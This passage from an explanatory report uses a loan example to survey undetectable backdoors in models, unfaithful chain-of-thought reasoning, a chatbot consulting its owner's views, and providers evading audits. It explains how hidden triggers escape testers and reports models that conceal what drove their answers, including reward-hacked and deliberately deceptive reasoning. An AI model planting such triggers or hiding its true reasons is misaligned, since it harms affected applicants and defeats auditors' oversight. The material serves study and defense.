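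Unlike a human analyst, an agent can repeat its work from the same starting point. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on many random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They then divide how often it chooses that analysis on parts where the result is favourable by how often it chooses it overall. A ratio of 1 means the results did not influence the choice. One agent had a ratio of 2.42 on data about immigration and support for welfare, even though it had tried to restrain its own search. Multiplying the reported p-value by the ratio corrects for the selection, so a p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.07 and no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

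This method can detect an unregistered search, but it corrects statistical tests and would not restore Smith's loan. It also assumes that the person wrote the instructions without looking at the results. If someone kept rewriting them until the agent produced a convenient answer, rerunning the agent would not reveal that part of the selection.

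## Hidden triggers in model weights and the proofs that some cannot be found

Someone who plants a backdoor in a model keeps a secret key, and can use it months later to get a chosen verdict for an applicant nobody had heard of during training. By contrast, someone who edits or picks a model to change the decision about Mr Smith has to know about him before the model is final.

Suppose a supplier builds a loan model that approves any application in which the last three digits of the income and the last three digits of the loan amount match a secret pair of numbers. An applicant who learns the pair from the supplier can get a loan by changing a few digits on the form. If those digits vary at random, one application in a million matches by chance. A bank that measures accuracy on 10,000 past borrowers therefore has a 1% chance of including a match, and an auditor who sends 400 test applications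 has a 0.04% chance. The backdoor also barely changes the demographic parity gap.

This crude version has two weaknesses. Anyone who can read the model's rules may find the condition, and anyone who learns the two numbers can use them. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that avoid one or both weaknesses.

### Backdoors based on digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a model and produces a key, and the second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's output flips. They call the backdoor undetectable if every efficient test for telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one has only a negligible advantage over guessing, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the problem's size.

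Their construction for arbitrary models uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a string of digits, the signature, for any message, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends at least on the existence of such functions.

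The backdoored model divides each application into three parts: the main content, one digit that can encode a desired verdict, and some unimportant digits that can hold a signature. If the unimportant digits are a valid signature of the other two parts, the model returns the desired verdict. Otherwise, it returns the original model's verdict.

Black-box tests fail because the original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes no efficient tester can do. Both models therefore give the same answer to every query an efficient tester can come up with.

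Even a tester with the full weights can't find an input on which the two models differ. But they may recognise the signature check inside the network and conclude that there is a backdoor, so the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to testers with black-box access. The signatures also protect the supplier from its own customers, because someone who has collected many triggered applications still can't produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

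Training the model a little further on the bank's own data will not necessarily damage the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size, with the same outputs, whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A bank that checked would presumably notice that its training had no effect.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

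For white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple type of network built on random Fourier features. It computes

score = Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the applicant's record, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and each wᵢ is a weight. The sign of the score decides the verdict. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The lists gᵢ come from a normal distribution and never change.

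A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. The supplier picks a secret vector k and draws the lists gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then flips the sign of every cosine. For example, if three weighted cosines are 0.5, −0.9 and 0.1, their total is −0.3 and the applicant is unsuccessful. Flipping the signs changes the total to +0.3, so the applicant succeeds.

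To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish ordinary random lists from lists that line up with an unknown direction. Cryptographers call this problem continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. If that belief is right, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data.

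This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the signature-based one. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and then reverse any other decision.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

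These results also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. A model is robust if no small change to an input can reverse its output. For any training method that such a construction covers, a supplier can produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input can be changed slightly to reverse the model's output.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the scheme with standard scientific software. Their test network had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. It was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%), and the key reversed 87% of its decisions. Changing one setting raised this to more than 99%. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant difference from a clean model.

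These results are good evidence that the scheme works without special cryptographic tools, but much weaker evidence that it is undetectable at this size. Collins and colleagues point out that the lattice problems may not be hard in so few dimensions, and they did not try a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They add that the key holder makes the same change to every application, which could leave a pattern in the bank's logs.

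### Backdoors that no test can reliably find

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to cover all tests, however slow, for deeper networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Their backdoor makes distant inputs produce similar outputs, unlike the 2022 backdoors, which make similar inputs produce different outputs.

For example, suppose a tiny first layer multiplies three inputs by 0.8, −1.1 and 0.3 and adds the results. The records (5, 2, 7) and (6, 3, 8) both become 3.9, because the multipliers add up to zero, so adding 1 to every input doesn't change the sum. In a real network, the layer computes m such sums from n inputs, and the key is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which all m sums are close to zero.

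With three inputs, anyone can find the key by trying all eight combinations. With hundreds of inputs that is impossible, and finding a comparably good key is as hard as the lattice problems. The trainer avoids the search by choosing the key first and then drawing random rows that nearly cancel along it. The later layers must roughly preserve differences, because stretching them much would make the final outputs drift apart, and shrinking them much might let outsiders find near-matches unrelated to the key.

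Choosing the key first makes matrices with many working keys more likely than matrices with few. If m is much smaller than n, nearly all matrices have a similar number of working keys, so this distortion is small. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

An efficient test can come close to that limit by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. With 10,000 inputs and 100 sums, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but chance typically shifts it by about 1,400. The test's advantage is therefore about 0.03, which is small but not what cryptographers would call negligible. If a supplier planted such backdoors in several thousand models, an auditor could detect the practice by pooling the totals.

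Bogdanov and colleagues measure how useful the key is by its strength. This is the smallest difference in output between two distinct inputs that any efficient program can achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. If outsiders can get the difference down to 0.01 at best and the key guarantees 0.00001, the strength is 1,000. If the strength is below 1, the key is useless because outsiders do better without it. In their theorem, strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), reduced by a factor that depends on the later layers.

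Their experiments don't yet match the theorem. With 100 inputs and 10 sums, the key brought the first layer's output down to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three simple search methods reached 0.03. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical guarantee fails for a key this extreme, although efficient tests might still miss it. They also trained a network on clothing images, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Here √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is too large to reassure the person hiding the backdoor, and they left the exact distance to later work.

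They also criticise the 2022 paper for not comparing the key holder's power with everyone else's, and report that the strength of the Fourier-features backdoor is below 1. Consistent with this, Collins and colleagues found that a random fake key reversed 49% of decisions, so an outsider could presumably reverse most decisions after a few tries. The proof of undetectability still holds, but it implies that outsiders can manipulate honest networks of this type just as easily, since no efficient program can tell the two kinds of network apart.

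The 2026 key is strong in their sense, but it would not help Smith much, because his altered application gets almost the same score as his original one, which was too low. The backdoor would matter more in a system that compares cases by their outputs, such as one that looks for duplicate benefit claims, because two very different claims could look like the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove that it trained the model.

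### Extensions to image classifiers

Two groups tried in 2026 to achieve white-box undetectability in networks that people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a trained image classifier, add a faint signal to some weights in its last layers and cover the signal with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from a copy with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, triggered images got the attacker's chosen label more than 93% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all their datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12.

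The dispute about this proof is over whether the noisy copy counts as clean. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it does because, under a condition on how confidently the original classifies images, the noise alone never changes an output, so a sound detector should not flag it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training doesn't produce such copies. The objection is serious because the proof does not rule out a test that recognises the added noise. An auditor with such a test could reject both the noisy copy and the backdoored model, though they would occasionally reject a harmless model whose supplier had added noise for no obvious reason.

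Eggen and colleagues instead amplify a direction that a trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture, without proof, that no practical test works for an auditor without a clean copy of the model. Across 16 pairs of classes, the trigger succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases, and the detector Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor. However, the same altered images often fooled the untouched network too. The backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95% for a network that labelled cars as trucks, but from 0% to 89% for one that confused two types of white blood cell. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but dropped by nine points in one case.

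The guarantees differ enough that a claim of "undetectability" means little without the conditions in this table.

| Construction | Models covered | Auditor's access | Assumption | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Efficient ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Networks with one layer of random cosine features | White-box | Lattice problems are hard | Efficient ones |
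| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Networks with one layer of random ReLU units | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient ones |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box | None for undetectability; lattice problems for strength | All, apart from a small advantage |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient ones, if the noisy copy counts as clean |
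| Eggen and colleagues | Two common types of image classifier | White-box, without a clean copy | Conjecture only | No proof |

### Triggers taught through false labels

All of these constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who controls only the training labels has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any trigger planted through labels alone.

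Suppose a data contractor marks applicants as "repaid" whenever their records meet a secret condition, and the model learns from 5,000 examples to approve such records. The training program has then learned the condition from those examples, so an auditor with 5,000 similar examples, each marked as meeting the condition or not, can use the same program to train a model that recognises triggers.

In the proof, the condition reaches the training program only through the labels, so running the program and then checking whether the backdoor fires is a way to learn the condition from examples. This method has the same error rate as the backdoor, so if the backdoor is reliable, the auditor can reliably reconstruct the condition. It also follows that false labels can't install a condition that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a signature check, and keeping a key secret doesn't change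 this.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the 16 numbers by secret weights, add the products, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows accuracy after training on 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would give 50%.

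| Rule | Backdoored model, training examples | Backdoored model, new examples | Auditor's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised many examples of the hard rule but did not generalise to new ones. Three published attacks hid the trigger in grammar, writing style or word choice. Their backdoors were 79% to 90% accurate, and the reconstructions were 80% to 88% accurate.

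The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the auditor already has representative labelled examples. Kaneko suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or investigations after an incident. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text, and an existing search tool proposed likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed.

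A bank's auditor would have a harder time. Kaneko's backdoored models printed a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, so anyone could tell which inputs had set them off, but an improper loan approval looks like any other. If the contractor used the trigger for a dozen friends, the auditor would have at most a dozen examples and wouldn't know which they were. Even the training data would be of limited help, because a false "repaid" label looks the same as a true one. The theorem also concerns only reconstruction, so it doesn't give an auditor a way to discover that a model has a backdoor.

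### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An institution may be able to disable a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser and others studied this approach in a 2025 paper under the name "oblivious defense". Kaneko considers it the natural response when nobody can get examples of the trigger.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had already analysed a method that adds random noise to the input. The bank makes several copies of Smith's record, changes each one slightly at random, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. If the trigger is in the last few digits, the noise scrambles it. The researchers proved that any two records within a chosen distance of each other get almost the same average score, no matter how the supplier built the model. The averaged model also stays about as accurate as the original if the true risk changes smoothly from one applicant to similar ones.

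More noise blocks larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. A supplier that knows how much noise the bank uses can design a trigger that survives it, so the bank has to keep the amount secret or use enough noise that any surviving trigger would need a conspicuous change to the form. Training the model further is a less dependable defense. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, it weakened some backdoors much more than others.

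### Loan models and language models

Many lending models are scoring formulas or collections of decision trees with a few dozen inputs. None of the white-box theorems covers these models, and their short inputs make cryptographic backdoors hard to build. The signature construction needs an input longer than the signature, which in practice means hundreds of binary digits. An applicant couldn't change that many digits unnoticed on a form with 14 fields. The key of Bogdanov and colleagues would be easy to find, since 14 inputs allow only 16,384 combinations of +1 and −1, which a computer can try almost instantly.

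A crude trigger like the secret pair of numbers is more plausible in such a model. It would probably pass a black-box audit because so few inputs contain it, but there is no proof that it would stay hidden from someone who reads the model. Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a class of models is efficiently learnable from examples, an efficient defender can flag triggered inputs as they arrive. They also showed, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, that no such defence works for every model of reasonable size.

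A language model that reads whole case files takes in enough text to contain a signature. If it gives yes-or-no verdicts, the black-box theorem applies, and no feasible number of test queries can show that it has no backdoor. The white-box results for language models are less worrying so far. Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to hide backdoors in language models using program obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical and note that even models without a backdoor would have to contain obfuscated circuits. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model so that no efficient tester can make the hidden behaviour appear. Eggen and colleagues observe that this does not make the backdoor undetectable to someone reading the weights.

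Nobody has proved that a practical language model can hide a backdoor from an auditor with full access, or that such an auditor would find one. For now, researchers have to find out by experiment whether tests can reveal a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests.

The theorems assume that the auditor starts without a triggered input, but every use of a backdoor creates one. If a bank keeps the exact applications it received and the version of the model that judged them, an auditor can rerun each approval with the application's least important digits changed. Under the signature scheme, this change invalidates the signature, and the score returns to what the original model would have given. Scores for applications without a trigger would rarely change much. The check takes one extra query per approval. A trigger designed to survive noise would require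 larger changes, which would also alter the scores of more untampered applications.

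## False reasons written by language models and how readers judge them

A bank that explains its loan refusals with LIME or a rule list needs a separate tool to produce the reason, whereas a language model can both make the decision and explain it. It can read Mr Smith's file, refuse the loan and write a paragraph about his high debts. The model generates this paragraph like any other text, and it may omit the factor that decided the outcome, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

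Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, often in a separate block of "thinking" text that the customer may never see. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, the share was 16 of 42.

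### How often the reasoning omits what mattered

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test and found that such cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models and found that, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

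Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that the hint favoured. Another model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and it had little to do with the models' size. It also depended on the hint. (The table omits the sixth kind, which reordered the options and changed few answers.)

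| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from a key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages are rough. A second method, which judged the same cases using keyword rules and three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, the two methods gave 68% and 99%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 75%, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Both studies still found many omissions, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

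The visible answer omits much more than the thinking text does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That is a strong claim, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question has to leave out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, if the bank bases Smith's letter on the visible answer and discards the thinking text, it loses the better record of why he was refused.

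### Omissions in loan decisions

Researchers have found similar omissions without planting artificial hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. A program proposed features that might affect the verdict, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and counted how often the verdict changed in each direction. It reported a feature if the changes favoured one version by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the verdict changed.

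In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. In the rejection, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, while in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the verdict changed.

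The effects the program reported were all small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Those involving gender or race favoured women and minority applicants, though Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other differences between the altered applications may have affected the direction of these effects. Two models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details in its reasoning much more often than the other models did, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant.

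A related test is whether a reader can predict the verdict from the reasoning. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work, when honesty would cost you a raise. They showed another model about 1,000 words of the reasoning, cut off before the decision. It correctly predicted about 97% of the recommendations to be honest, but only about 53% of the recommendations to deceive. Much of the reasoning weighed both options evenly and could have led to either recommendation. If loan assessments are similarly balanced, someone could reverse a verdict without rewriting most of the reasons.

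### Is an omission a false reason?

Researchers disagree about how much these results count against written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since reasoning that leaves out one factor may still be accurate about the others. In the loan example, the applicant's debts may have counted against the application, so the explanation could be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. An explicit statement that religion played no part, however, would be false.

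METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that most safety analyses don't need a complete account of every step of a model's reasoning. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, an examiner can learn a lot from what it writes there.

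This defence is more convincing for a long plan than for a loan decision. A model may be able to judge a one-page application without writing anything, and even when it needs written steps to work out a debt ratio, it can leave out other things that influenced its decision. An applicant also needs to know which factor changed the result, which is what the tests of hints and altered applications measure.

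### Why deliberate falsification is hard to recognise

When a feature changes a bank's verdicts but is missing from the written reasons, the omission is strong evidence of tampering only if honest models rarely do the same. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 banks have tampered with their models, that tampered models always omit the feature, and that honest ones omit it 30% of the time, roughly the average in Young's tests. An auditor would find the omission at all 10 dishonest banks and at 297 honest ones, so only about 3% of the banks with the omission would have tampered.

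Collecting more cases from the same bank doesn't necessarily help to show tampering, because an untampered model can repeatedly omit the same feature from its reasons, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with religion. Comparing altered applications can show that the reasons are unfaithful, but evidence of intent has to come from records such as the model's instructions, its training history and the logs of the software around it.

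Arcuschin and colleagues tested their program on biases they had planted by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. The program caught 34 of the 40 biases. It missed the other six because the model that checked the reasoning wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as mentions of the feature behind the bias. This is a good detection rate, but the program's report would not show whether a bias was planted or accidental.

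### Where someone in control can intervene

Someone who controls the system can change the written reasons by altering the model's instructions, its training or the software that handles its output. *When AI Persuades* gives the example of a medical advice tool whose prompt templates and style of explanation are set centrally, so a change there would affect every explanation. If software rewrites the text afterwards, readers can be given false reasons even when the model's chain of thought is faithful.

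An instruction or preference can also reach the model through a document it retrieves. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each test included a sign of the user's views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. The researchers checked whether the answer matched those views and whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to them.

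The important measure is the share of all answers that follow the preference with no record of that decision in the reasoning. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those, the share is 20%. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference arrived through a tool. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, though the researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without seeing the preference.

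Gema and colleagues also asked a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to pick out the tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning too improved the score by at most 0.019, and had no clear benefit when the preference came through a tool. Instructing the tested models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models but widened it in four. Telling them that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

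Training can separate a model's behaviour from its stated reasons even if nobody intends it. Young describes a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which models rewarded for results during training learned to exploit hints but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecepChain*, also deliberately trained models to give wrong answers with ordinary-looking reasoning. People and a model acting as judge struggled to tell it from honest reasoning.

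### The chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. When Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the response referred to Musk's views. TechCrunch got similar results on several other controversial topics.

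Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from the chatbot's visible reasoning: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." The independent researcher Simon Willison also reproduced the behaviour. In comments to the Associated Press, reposted in Willison (2025), he described watching the chatbot search X, Musk's social network, for what Musk had posted.

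xAI acknowledged the problem within days. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company's explanation was that when someone asked the model what it thought, it inferred that it should align with xAI or Musk and went looking for Musk's positions. xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

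This account is plausible, and none of these reports contains evidence that anyone told the model to follow Musk. They also don't establish whether something in its training encouraged this behavior, or how much the searches changed its answers. The 54 citations show what the model consulted, but not what it would have answered without those sources. A new instruction might stop the searches without removing a tendency to agree with Musk, because a model can learn a famous person's views from its training data. Comparing the model's answers with Musk's known positions before and after the change could test this.

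*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to refer to this case when it warns about models that covertly serve one person or organisation. Grok's behaviour was undisclosed but not well hidden, since ordinary users found it by reading the reasoning. If xAI had shown only the final answers, users would have had to compare many of them with Musk's opinions to find it.

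### Law students and a biased bail model

A knowledgeable reader might find a false reason suspicious even if it is hard to detect from the text. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which features a bail model should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

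Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of three surrogate models, which matched its decisions in 97% to 99% of cases. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| A surrogate that used race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
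| A surrogate that used none of these four | 70% |
| A surrogate that used jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. But the difference between 9.1% and 88% is very large even for such small groups. The students read the explanations competently, and many based their judgement on whether race and gender appeared. They could use their legal knowledge to judge what a bail model should use, but not to find out what this one used. A warning that the explanations described only correlations didn't prevent the mistake.

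The other six students could ask for explanations split by features such as race and gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this method works, but the result makes sense because they could look for the bias directly.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* tested how people judge explanations written by a language model. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. The explanations for correct and wrong answers came from the same set of templates, which varied the type of argument, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation.

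| Cases | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Reader relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

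The near-tie in the first row is the paper's main result, but it makes readers look more gullible than they were overall because it leaves out everyone who caught an error from their own knowledge and gave that as their reason. Across all questions, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than correct ones. The study also had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so it can't measure how much of the trust came from the explanations.

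The results for medicine and business are more worrying, because people trusted wrong answers in those fields more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more on hard questions, by 0.2 points. The most persuasive explanations usually combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations, while flattery often reduced trust. A bank's refusal letter would naturally have a neutral tone and include figures.

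Shen and colleagues gave readers much less chance to catch errors. They asked 15 people to judge mathematical reasoning, with 30 seconds for each response and instructions not to check it step by step. People trusted the deceptive reasoning nearly as often as honest reasoning. They trusted the output of an older method, which left odd phrases in the text, over 25 percentage points less often on average. The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated between 81% and nearly 100% of the deceptive responses plausible, depending on the model and the set of questions. These results apply to a quick reading. A reader with more time and a calculator would presumably find many of the errors, and a newer model judge might too.

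### Which readers and tasks resist best

People resisted false explanations best when they could check the answer against what they already knew. In *When AI Persuades*, readers who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 1.29 points below correct ones, and the difference was just as large for easy questions. Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust by nearly 0.6 points when the answer was wrong, compared with 0.19 for those with less formal education. People aged 18 to 24 lowered it by 0.14 and those over 65 by 1.07, though the oldest group was small.

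The paper also lists people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable, but its figures support this less clearly. This group rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61 on average, and correct answers at 5.78, a larger difference than in the groups with less initial trust. They were more trusting in general but no worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The participants were members of the public and students answering exam questions, with little at stake. A loan officer or judge might read more carefully, or might have less time and more reason to accept the recommendation, like the ICE officers who almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. The exam questions also had correct answers that a reader might know. Smith knows his own income and debts but not how the bank treated other applicants, so he can spot a false figure in the letter but not a missing factor.

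*When AI Persuades* proposes, but does not test, a defence in which software checks every number and citation in an explanation and labels those it can't verify. This would stop a model from inventing a statistic to support a refusal. It would not have helped in the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, where both explanations discussed the same financial details and the applications differed only in religion.

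## Auditing by queries when the provider may answer falsely

An auditor can test a model's decisions rather than rely on its stated reasons, by sending it cases and comparing the answers for different groups. This works only if the auditor gets the same answers customers get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it. A social network could therefore run a lenient moderation model during the audit and bring back the strict one afterwards.

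An auditor could instead pose as an ordinary customer. That may be possible on a public website but is harder with a bank that checks each applicant's identity and credit history. Audits can also go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

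### Scam advertisements in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators who were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram searched for them in the Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on both platforms. Meta, which owns the platforms, feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Reuters reviewed internal documents about Meta's response and published its findings in December 2025. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints the investigation.

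Meta removed scam advertisements more aggressively in general, but it also focused on the regulators' searches. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most when looking for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and then none for four days in a row. A legislator from the governing party said fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

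Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone is right that the deleted advertisements were really gone, and each search gave a true answer at the time. But the search results were no longer a fair sample of the advertisements. Suppose that 1,000 scam advertisements contain the searched words and 9,000 do not. Deleting the first 1,000 removes a tenth of the scams, but a regulator who repeats the usual searches will find none. A provider that knows an auditor's queries can do much the same with a decision model, by correcting the answers to those queries and leaving the rest as they were.

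### Catching changed answers with canaries

A dishonest bank needs to change very few answers to hide a demographic parity gap. In the earlier example, where the groups were equal in size and the gap exceeded the tolerance by 0.05, changing ten of the 400 answers was enough. The minimum number of changes is proportional to the size of the smaller group, so the gap is even easier to hide when the groups are unequal. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the smaller group, two changes can hide the same excess.

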